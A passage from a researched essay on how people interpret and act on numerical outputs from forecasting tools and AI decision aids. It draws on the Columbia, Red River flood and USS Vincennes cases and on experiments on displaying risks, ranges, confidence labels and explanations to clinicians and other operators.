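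$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}.$$

Here $p$ is the depth of the damage, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. $V$ is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the board estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. At the same speed and density, the formula predicts that a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across will go about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder, which was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across. No one had tested whether the formula held at that size.

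Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests, and because the formula did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* reported investigators' early view that the engineers had dismissed the result arbitrarily.

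"Arbitrarily" seems too harsh. Adjusting an estimate for a known bias is good practice, and the tougher layer did exist. The mistake was assuming that a bias measured on small pieces would be the same for a piece hundreds of times larger. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but didn't consult more experienced colleagues.

According to Spaceflight Now's list of the board's findings, the fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles, reinforced carbon-carbon. The accident therefore also did not show that the computer had been right about the tiles. For the leading edge, the engineers had a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the debris paths they considered ended at the leading edge, and its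 angle was 21 degrees.

They also set this warning aside, reasoning that foam is less dense than ice. That is true, but the foam had about 500 times the volume of the test ice. Some engineers were uneasy about the reasoning, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

Inspecting Columbia's wing would have been better than relying on a number calculated outside the tested range. Engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, but NASA's managers ultimately declined to obtain them. Those managers had never received a full account of how uncertain the analysis was. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, also told a meeting that there wasn't much they could do about any damage.

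That belief may have mattered more than the estimate. Like a nurse whose emergency team is slow, managers who expect little benefit from acting will act only when the risk is higher. If they think nothing can be done, even a very high risk gives them no reason to act.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for judging debris damage. It also recommended a launch schedule that matched the agency's resources, because managers had worried about how the foam would affect the next flight.

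The failures here were in combining the estimate with other evidence and in deciding what to do, but the framework assumes that one operator does both. At NASA, one group interpreted the numbers and another made the decision, and much of the uncertainty did not reach the second group.

### A flood higher than any on record

In the spring of 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* puts the peak at East Grand Forks at 54.35 feet. That was 5.35 feet above the agency's spring outlook of 49 feet and 5.55 feet above the previous record.

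Forecasters predict a river's height partly from a *rating curve*, which shows how high the water stands for a given flow. The curve comes from past measurements, so above the record they have to extend it by judgement. On 15 April, measurements of the flow showed that ice was holding the river 1.44 feet above the curve. The National Weather Service's timeline shows that its forecast of the peak didn't change that day or the next morning:

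| Forecast issued | River at the time | Forecast peak |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 April, 4:30 p.m. | 43.7 ft | 50 ft |
| 15 April, 1:30 p.m. | 45.3 ft | 50 ft |
| 15 April, 9:34 p.m. | 46.4 ft | 50 ft |
| 16 April, 9:50 a.m. | 47.5 ft | 50 ft |

The forecast on the morning of 16 April was for the river to rise more slowly and reach 50 feet on 22 or 23 April. By 4 p.m. it had risen another 0.9 feet. Anyone watching the gauge had some reason to doubt the forecast, although a river's rise can slow as it nears its peak and spreads out.

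The agency then raised its forecast in steps of half a foot to a foot, reaching 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. In its own assessment, the agency calls this "stair-stepping" and says it affected people's decisions. A town might take each new figure as final, raise its levees just enough to meet it, and then have to raise them again.

The steps themselves were a clue that the forecast was still too low. A forecast that already reflects all the evidence should be about as likely to fall as to rise at its next revision. Going from 50 to 54 feet in steps of this size takes between four and eight revisions. If each were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of them all going up would be between 1 in 16 and 1 in 256. Several rises in a row therefore suggest that the forecast is lagging behind the river and that the next figure will probably be higher still. But by the time the pattern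 was clear, the towns had very little time left.

Not everyone took the forecast as exact. On 16 April, the Army Corps of Engineers alerted its crews to raise the levee to 54 feet, four feet above the forecast peak. The river rose about four inches higher than that. At most other places on the river, the peak came within one or two feet of the outlook, so a four-foot margin would have been generous there. With only a single figure, the towns could not tell that their own forecast was much less certain.

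The National Weather Service reported that the flood caused about $4 billion of damage, including $3.6 billion around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks. In its assessment, the agency recommended that forecast offices consider coordinating earlier when the risk of flooding is high. Minnesota Public Radio (2007) reported that by the tenth anniversary, the agency was receiving satellite updates of river levels, and its model included submerged bridges that had held back the water in 1997.

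Of the five cases, this is the closest to a tool that reports only a quantity. The forecast gave a river height, and the towns had to decide how high to build and when to leave. They had trouble interpreting the forecast because it came without a margin of error, and they could do little to check it except watch the river.

### A correct altitude on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, had correctly tracked it climbing the whole time.

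The main screens used by the captain, William Rogers, couldn't show altitude, which appeared on a small text display at each operator's console. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains that Rogers relied on spoken reports from his crew. When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the display in front of him. The aircraft was in fact above 11,000 feet and still climbing.

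Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship was also fighting a group of small Iranian boats, and one of its guns had jammed. The crew had warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and received no answer.

Two navy medical specialists suggested that the crew thought the aircraft was descending because the man making the reports, under stress and convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously changed the data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with distance, which really was falling, or read out only the distance and let others take it for altitude.

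Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a different explanation in *The Fog of War*. He writes that Aegis had replaced the airliner's original track number, 4474, with another and given 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

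The investigators' timeline lends this some support. A minute or two before the missiles left, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner was doing about 380 knots, but crew members remembered its speed as 445 or 450. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the airliner's new number, but someone could still have asked about its old number after the computer had reassigned it.

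If Cox is right, this was an extreme case of getting a percentage right but applying it to the wrong group.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the error changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude alone decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

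Trust in Aegis may also have kept another officer from speaking up. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson didn't say so because he assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes was giving its crew a better picture.

The investigators recommended that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, study the effects of combat stress and train crews to tell airliners from attackers. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

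The main failure was in reading the number, but the person who made the decision only heard someone else's version of it. Much of the problem was therefore in how the crew passed information on.

### AI estimates and civilian deaths

Armed forces also estimate how many civilians a planned strike might kill, and a commander then decides whether to go ahead. If the software gives only the estimate, its output is quantity-only, and people may die whether or not the commander approves the strike. AI could produce such estimates, but the public record for 2025 and 2026 contains too little information to judge how commanders have used them.

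An inquiry would need the estimate, a record of what the commander saw, the other evidence available and a reliable count of the dead. The Vincennes investigators had second-by-second recordings and the crew's testimony. Even so, Cox notes, the first public version of their report left out that the ship had entered Iranian waters.

As with the nurse's 18%, testing the software's calibration would take many cases. If the software estimated two civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, the strikes should kill about 200 civilians in total, and a count of 500 would mean the software was badly wrong. Outsiders can't make this comparison unless the armed forces publish their estimates, including those for strikes that killed nobody.

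### What accidents can't show

Accident reports make checks look less effective than they are. Suppose pilots enter a badly wrong weight 100,000 times, and each of four independent checks catches 90% of the errors that reach it. The checks stop 99,990 errors and miss ten. Investigators who study those ten will find that all four checks failed each time, and may conclude that checking is useless.

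The same calculation shows why the checks have to be independent. If two of the four only compare the laptop's figures with a copy of the same figures, as one check did in Melbourne, they can't catch a wrong weight, and 1,000 errors get through instead of ten.

Looking only at accidents also leaves out the times when people rightly trusted a number. During the 1997 flood, the National Weather Service issued 163 forecasts of above-record levels on the Red River and its tributaries. It judged their overall quality excellent, with problems at only three places. Someone who knew only about East Grand Forks might decide never to trust an above-record forecast, which would have been a mistake almost everywhere else on the river.

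The engineers had understandable reasons to doubt the prediction that Columbia's damage went deeper than the tiles. They knew that the formula tended to overestimate damage, and earlier shuttles had lost foam and come home safely. The prediction looks like a clearer warning in hindsight than it did at the time, but that doesn't excuse the decision not to look at the wing.

Knowing the outcome can change what witnesses remember. One member of the Vincennes crew recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The recordings showed that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The investigators could correct this memory because they had the recordings, but they couldn't recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

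Learning from one accident can also make the opposite kind more likely. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. Afterwards, the navy revised its rules and stressed that captains in the Gulf didn't have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Having seen the harm a missed threat could do, it lowered the action threshold, the level of risk at which a captain should shoot. Fourteen months later, Rogers fired on an airliner, and investigators included the memory of Stark among the reasons for his decision.

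## How should the number be displayed?

A better display might have helped in some of these accidents. The large screens on Vincennes couldn't show altitude, and the river forecast gave a single height without a margin of error. But a new display can cause new mistakes, as the bracket around the temperature forecast did. Most of the evidence on display design comes from studies of students and the public, though a few studies included doctors.

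### Percentages, frequencies and dots

Doctors interpret the same test result differently depending on its format. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, asked 874 doctors, most of them in Britain, about a woman with a 50% chance of an invented disease who then tested positive. The test is positive for 60% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients with the same 50% chance before testing, 300 of the 500 who are ill test positive, and so do 50 of the 500 who are well. Her chance of being ill after the positive test is 300/350, or about 86%.

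Every doctor received the accuracy figures in a short text, and three groups also received a different diagram each. The first was a nomogram, a chart on which the reader draws a straight line from the old probability to the new one. The second was a tree that divided 1,000 patients into ill and well, then into positive and negative test results. The third was a curve for reading off the new probability.

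| Format | Gave the right probability | Would treat the patient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and tree | 35.3% | 64.3% |
| Text and curve | 39.9% | 65.1% |

The curve seems to have changed treatment choices by changing the doctors' estimates, because its effect on treatment disappeared once the researchers controlled for each doctor's probability estimate. The tree was the best format, and 84% of the doctors who had it could say that 300 patients with a positive result were ill, but only 35% gave the right probability, 300 divided by 350. This is a good argument for tools that finish the calculation and show the probability.

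*Development and Usability of ADappt* reports that clinicians who helped design a dementia-risk tool preferred percentages to a table or bar chart, which they found unclear at a glance. A frequency such as "18 of every 100 patients with records like this one" takes more space than "18%", but it includes the reference class, which people otherwise have to guess. An *icon array* shows the same 100 patients as small figures, with 18 of them shaded.

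For a quantity with many possible values, such as the height of a river, a designer can use a *quantile dotplot*. To draw one with 20 dots, the software divides the possible heights into 20 equally probable slices and puts a dot in the middle of each. Every dot then represents a 5% chance. Here is an invented forecast, with heights rounded to the nearest foot:

| 47 ft | 48 ft | 49 ft | 50 ft | 51 ft | 52 ft | 53 ft | 54 ft |
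|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| ● | ●● | ●●●● | ●●●●● | ●●●● | ●● | ● | ● |

If a town's levee holds back water up to 51.5 feet, four dots lie above that level. Each dot represents a 5% chance, so the chance of a flood is 20%, which the town could not have worked out from the single figure "50 feet". A town that would act on a 10% risk should raise the levee.

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such plots lead to better decisions. Each of 408 people recruited online decided 40 times when to go to a bus stop. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for each minute they stayed at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The coins counted towards their pay. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come.

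The researchers scored each decision by its expected payoff, as a percentage of the highest possible expected payoff, so that luck didn't affect the scores. By the last round, people who saw 50 dots scored 97%, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw a curve showing the chance that the bus was still to come did nearly as well.

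Forecasts in words were less dependable. People who read the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving hardly improved with practice, while those who read the 60% or 99% version did much better. A sentence gives only one point on the curve, which may not be the one people need for their decision.

Dotplots have drawbacks too. Until someone explained them, people in pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024) didn't know how to read them and found them vaguer than a smooth curve. The bus riders also had 40 rounds of practice with immediate feedback, whereas a town may face a record flood once in a generation. A dotplot adds little for a yes-or-no event, because it shows an 18% chance as 18 dots out of 100.

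### How wide a range should be

A range takes less space than a dotplot, but its width can change what people do. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, asked people to play an electricity-grid operator and cut the power if the wind seemed likely to exceed 50 miles an hour and start a fire. They cite earlier research in which people were more cautious when the forecast showed a 95% range than when it showed a 50% range.

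This makes sense if people cut the power whenever the range crosses the 50-mile line. A range that covers a share $c$ of the possible outcomes, with equal shares left out above and below, has a probability of

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

above its upper edge. Someone who follows this rule acts at a 25% risk with a 50% range, and at a 2.5% risk with a 95% range. The designer who chooses the width has then chosen the action threshold too, probably without meaning to.

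In Fygenson and colleagues' task, the payments determine the right threshold for cutting the power. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct choice, paid 2 cents whenever they cut the power, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind exceeded the limit. If the probability of exceeding the limit is $p$, leaving the power on earns an average of $5-15p$ cents and cutting it earns $5p-2$, so cutting is better when $p$ is above 35%. The wind has a 35% chance of exceeding the upper edge of a 30% range, so that width would match this threshold, but a town with a 10% threshold would need an 80% range. No single width suits users with different thresholds, which is one reason to use dots.

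### A second number for confidence

Some tools add a figure or label showing how reliable each output is. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students and a version of the vehicle-selection task. An aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students had learned, correctly, that the aid was right 90% of the time with the first label and 60% with the second.

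Students were more likely to accept recommendations marked "highly confident", whether they were correct or wrong. They accepted 91% of the correct recommendations with that label and 87% of those marked "somewhat confident". But they rejected only 64% of the wrong recommendations marked "highly confident", compared with 74% of the other wrong ones. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The published rates imply that students with labels chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with about 84% for students without them.

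One reason may be that both labels meant the aid was probably right. A student with no other evidence should have followed the recommendation under either label, so students could use the label to decide when to look harder but not when to choose the other vehicle. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on icing in flight, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence level followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was sensible in that experiment but meant they also rejected the quarter of it that was correct.

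Earlier work on graded alarms also found benefits. In Wiczorek and Manzey's study, people did better with alarms that had a middle level, "potentially too high", than with alarms that showed only "ok" or "too high". They were doing another task at the same time, which is closer to a nurse's situation than a student giving one screen undivided attention. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people rely more on such cues when they have less time to check. However, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded information when people judged whether a picture had more blue or orange dots, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated ship-collision task.

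The graded alarms are better evidence for showing a probability than for adding a second number to it. Their levels indicated how likely a problem was, and "18%" already does that in finer steps.

A confidence label can also push people in the wrong direction. In the first of Fygenson and colleagues' three experiments, 296 members of the public saw some forecasts with a note that the forecasters' confidence was low. The note made them more likely to cut the power when the risk was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%, as if doubt moved every risk towards the middle. That was fairly reasonable, since the risks in the experiment averaged about 42%. On a ward where 3% of patients deteriorate, a nurse who doubts a forecast of 18% and has no other evidence should usually lower it towards 3%.

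In the later experiments, participants rated red, yellow and green as a natural way to show danger, even though the colours stood for confidence. A green "high confidence" mark beside a 60% risk of deterioration could therefore look like good news.

Clinicians who helped to design the risk calculator in *Development and Usability of ADappt* wanted confidence intervals, but a range around a probability is less useful than it seems. Suppose the nurse's 18% could equally well be 8% or 28%. Half of such patients have a risk of 8% and half have 28%, so 18 of every 100 will deteriorate, just as if all of them had a risk of 18%. If the only choices are calling the team and waiting, the range doesn't change the decision.

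The range matters if the nurse can find out more. If a miss counts as three false alarms, as in the earlier example with a 25% threshold, waiting with 100 patients whose average risk is 18% causes 18 misses, or 54 units of harm. Suppose that taking the vital signs again shows which 50 patients have a risk of 28% and which 50 have a risk of 8%. The nurse calls the team for the higher-risk group, which produces 36 false alarms, and waits with the others, which produces 4 misses, or 12 units. The total falls to 48. If the range had been 17% to 19%, no check could have changed the decision, because every patient's risk would have been below the threshold.

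Such a range is hard to check. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) explains that a patient's true probability can never be observed, so outside a simulation there is generally no direct way to test how often the ranges contain it. Ranges can also leave out important kinds of uncertainty. According to *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), a person's estimated risk varies greatly with the model and population the developers used, and more data can't fix this. A range that reflects only the number of patients in the data will therefore be too narrow.

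### Explanations in words

An explanation might help people catch errors, or it might just make the output more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with probabilities. In the main experiment on this question, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture from eight options. Twenty worked alone, and the others saw answers from an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the probability of each option, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

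The researchers measured *agreement*, the share of the AI's correct answers that a student chose, and *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which the student chose the right answer instead. They repeated the comparison with 80 students and verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Error recovery |
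|---|---|---:|---:|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Verbal reasoning | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Verbal reasoning | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The visual puzzles offer only thin evidence in favor of probabilities. There were 20 students with four wrong answers each, so the percentages represent about 30 recoveries out of 80 against 13 out of 80. The overall difference in recovery between the kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.055$). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the students didn't necessarily face the same errors.

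Error recovery depends on both noticing the AI's error and solving the puzzle. Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, so many who doubted the AI probably couldn't find a better answer. The probabilities may have helped simply by showing which option the AI ranked second.

On the verbal questions, written explanations did best, with clearly higher accuracy than probabilities (72.5% against 47.0%). One likely reason is that an explanation in words suits a problem in words. Another is that the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities didn't warn people about those errors. In the visual puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options, which could warn people that an answer was doubtful.

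Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but they were more confident.

None of these students oversaw a risk score. An explanation of "18%" would have to justify a probability that no single outcome can confirm, so a nurse would find it harder to test than a logical argument. Heat maps also did little to help the clinicians misled by a biased model.

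### Inputs and steps of the calculation

A tool can show its working instead of explaining the answer. Tatasciore and colleagues did this in half of their missions, using bars that showed each vehicle's calculated scores and which conditions the aid had counted. If the aid had left out rain on the route, for example, the bar had no rain symbol.

The students accepted more of the correct recommendations (91%, up from 86%) and decided about a second faster. But they rejected almost the same share of wrong ones as before (73% against 72%), even though the screen now showed the errors. The display made them more inclined to agree. This fits the earlier vehicle-selection experiment, in which calculated scores measurably improved choices only when shown with a recommendation.

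Overall, the research favours showing how a tool works. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that doing so had large benefits for accuracy and moderate ones for speed. In that paper's first experiment, students learned beforehand that the aid considered the distance between ships, the length of the detour and the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more and performed better than students in an earlier study, whose aid ignored the rules. The change in the aid could explain part of the difference.

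Most of the evidence from professionals is about which displays they like. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics tried a tool with several displays. They rated a chart of the patient's risk over time most useful (82.8 out of 100), followed by a list of the main risk factors (81.3). Their comments suggested that seeing the tool's reasoning increased their trust when it was medically plausible and made them reject the output faster when it wasn't. Rejecting implausible outputs helps when the tool is wrong, but it also means dismissing surprising results that are right.

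Which inputs a display shows may matter more than how many. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors completing specialist training in intensive care thought aloud as they planned treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One display listed which of a patient's features were typical and which were unusual compared with similar past patients. The typical features had no visible influence. But when the display marked a history of heart-valve disease as unusual, four of the five doctors who saw it looked for more evidence about the heart. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that the patient could tolerate more fluid.

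### Asking for the operator's estimate first

Judging each case before seeing the aid's answer didn't protect participants in the heart-sound study. A smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests why. Students who were least confident in their first answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Confidence is a useful guide only if it matches accuracy, and these students rated theirs 3.66 out of 5 on average, although only 37.0% of their first answers were right.

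Some professionals want to examine the case before they see the number. One of the doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted to examine the patient's data without relying on "someone to tell me". Others thought a list of unusual features would help only once they had formed an impression.

Recording nurses' own estimates also lets a hospital work out later how much the tool adds to them. Asking for one or two estimates a shift would probably produce better data than asking for one for every patient, because a nurse who sees 20 scores a shift would soon start typing anything to get past the question.

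### Risks that change with the plan

A nurse deciding whether to call the emergency team would like to know the risk if the team comes and the risk if it doesn't. Sivaraman and colleagues tested displays of this kind, covering eight types of AI information: typical features, unusual features, a risk score, a difference in risk between plans, how often other doctors had chosen a plan, whether those doctors had mostly agreed, the mere mention of a plan, and a recommended plan.

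Each doctor planned treatment for four patients, using a different display for each of three and no AI for the other. The software found the 100 most similar past patients and reported what had happened to them. It could show, for example, how many later needed vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

Very high or low risks mostly confirmed what the doctors already planned. One doctor who saw that a patient was unlikely to need vasopressors felt more confident about trying fluids first. Moderate risks led doctors to gather information. One doctor, told that a patient was "as likely as not" to need vasopressors, proposed giving a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded. This matches the threshold model, in which a test is worth more than immediate treatment when the probability is in the middle.

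In the interactive version, the doctor selected a plan and the software showed the risk among similar patients who had received it. The display also marked any statistically significant difference from the risk under other plans. When one plan had a clearly better outcome, doctors could infer a recommendation from the comparison, as they could from a red colour band, although the display made none. One doctor compared the death rates with and without diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and concluded that "giving diuretics is the way to go".

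Displaying a patient's risk with and without a treatment can mislead doctors, because past patients who received the treatment may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose that 10% of stable patients and 40% of unstable patients die, whether or not they receive diuretics. If 40 of the 50 patients who received diuretics were stable, about 8 of the 50 die. If only 10 of the 50 who didn't receive them were stable, about 17 die. The display would show a risk of 16% with diuretics and 34% without, and a doctor could easily mistake the difference for a benefit of the drugs.

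Listing treatment options may influence a doctor's decision even when the display doesn't rank them. For one patient, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics in some way. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of the 12 decided to. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With so few doctors, this difference could be chance. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure whether the decisions were good, so even if the displays had an effect, they may have reminded doctors of a sensible treatment or nudged them towards an unnecessary one.

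### The nurse's 18%, redesigned

The ward tool currently shows a bare "18%". A better version might look like this:

> **18%** risk of death on this ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours
>
> About 18 of every 100 patients with records like this one
>
> Six hours ago: 11%
>
> Oldest reading used: breathing rate 16, taken 9 hours ago
>
> Not counted: how the patient looks now, what relatives say
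>
> On this ward: of the last 400 patients shown 15–20%, 70 deteriorated

| Element | Reason for it | Does the reason rest on evidence from professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | People who don't know what a percentage refers to often guess wrongly | **No.** Mostly surveys of the public and students |
| Whole-number percentage | Clinicians found percentages clearer than a table or bar chart, and the public remembered whole numbers better | **Partly.** The clinicians gave preferences |
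| "18 of every 100" | It gives the reference class, and a tree of frequencies helped doctors to interpret a test | **Yes, indirectly.** The doctors had a different task |
| Earlier risk | Clinicians rated a chart of risk over time the most useful display | **Yes,** but only ratings |
| Oldest reading | Hotline workers who could open the original records often made good decisions despite wrong scores | **Yes, indirectly.** They had other evidence too |
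| What the tool didn't count | Radiologists seem to have counted shared evidence twice | **Yes** for the error, but not for this remedy |
| Results on this ward | Clinicians asked how a model performs, and these figures show whether 18% is about right | **Yes** for the request, but not for any effect on decisions |

The display has no colours, because a colour would build in somebody else's threshold and could be mistaken for a verdict. It has no confidence percentage, because nurses could confuse it with the risk and it brought students no overall benefit. If the tool can identify cases in which it is usually wrong, the result with pilots is a reason to reconsider including that percentage. The display has no written explanation, because the evidence on explanations comes from students and is mixed. It also leaves out a second figure for "if you call the team", because of the doctors' reactions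 to plan-dependent risks, at least until a trial has measured what calling achieves.

Six lines may still be too many for a nurse with several patients. The clinicians who liked the risk chart gave their tool as a whole only a marginal score for ease of use (63.9 out of 100). The ward's main screen could show the first two lines, and show the rest on request. But when an important reading is many hours old, the main screen should show the warning beside the 18%, because a nurse with no reason to doubt the number is unlikely to open a second screen to check it.

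## How are operators' errors with such tools studied?

The redesigned display for the ward is only a proposal, and testing it would take more than one kind of study. Researchers can show nurses wrong numbers and count how many they catch, but only with invented patients, since a hospital can't deliberately give nurses wrong numbers about real ones. The hospital can still record what happens to its real patients.

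### What each method can establish

In a laboratory task with planted errors, researchers know which outputs are wrong and assign the aids at random. If one group catches fewer errors, they can be fairly sure that the aid is the cause, but they are less sure that the result applies to real jobs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty used members of the public or other novices, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI, although that is often the easiest way to control which outputs are wrong.

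Simulators let professionals do something close to their own work. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe how the American nuclear regulator draws on experiments with licensed operators, records of their training, and studies of novices and former operators. Results from realistic scenarios are hard to compare because operators can reach a good outcome by many routes. To keep events on a similar course, the regulator's researchers put one of their own team in the crew as the senior operator, which gives the crew less freedom than a real one has. Professionals are also hard to recruit in large numbers, and the disputed nuclear experiment had only eight crews in each arm.

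A fault or technical limit sometimes creates a comparison by accident, as the false zeros did on the Allegheny hotline. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States whose software could show a child's risk score in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Using about 130,000 records, they found that teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk families, but the effects were small and faded over time.

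Natural experiments of this kind are rarely as good as random assignment. After the tool was introduced, morning teams chose to investigate 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average risk score was about the same. Haim and Vaithianathan didn't have exact records of which earlier cases went to morning meetings, so they couldn't properly check whether the gap existed before the tool.

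Logs and incident reports cover real work over long periods, but they usually have no comparison group. For example, the records showed that the radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI's findings, but not why. Accident investigators can find out much more about a single decision, but they already know the outcome, which can bias how they judge it.

A randomised field trial is the best way to find out whether a tool helps the people it is meant to help, because it makes a fair comparison under real working conditions.

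### A field trial of a bare score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen families, but the screen showed no score for the other families. If someone reported a family again, it stayed in the same group. The trial lasted 17 months and included 4,681 children.

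The score ranked children by their probability of entering foster care within two years. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a score of 20 meant that a child was among the 5% at highest risk. The probability also appeared in a corner of the screen, and was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. The software made no recommendation. It did not use the new allegation, so the teams had important evidence that the score did not reflect. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

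Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to the children. They counted six kinds of visit that can be signs of maltreatment, including visits for injuries, avoidable emergency visits and visits for exposure to drugs, and averaged them into an index of harm. They started counting 30 days after a family entered the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

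Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score. Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, though by the published standard error the data are compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. In a January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills had estimated the reduction at 29%. They chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them.

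Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, though they didn't investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later if the team had seen the score, although this difference was less certain.

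The teams' notes suggest a possible explanation for how the score could help people who didn't follow it. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Because the score already summarised the family's history, they may have had more attention left for how the new report fitted into it. But the score could also have simply reminded teams to think about the history, whatever number it showed, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

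Without the score, teams were also much more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but with it, the rates were about the same. This result depends on a small group, because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

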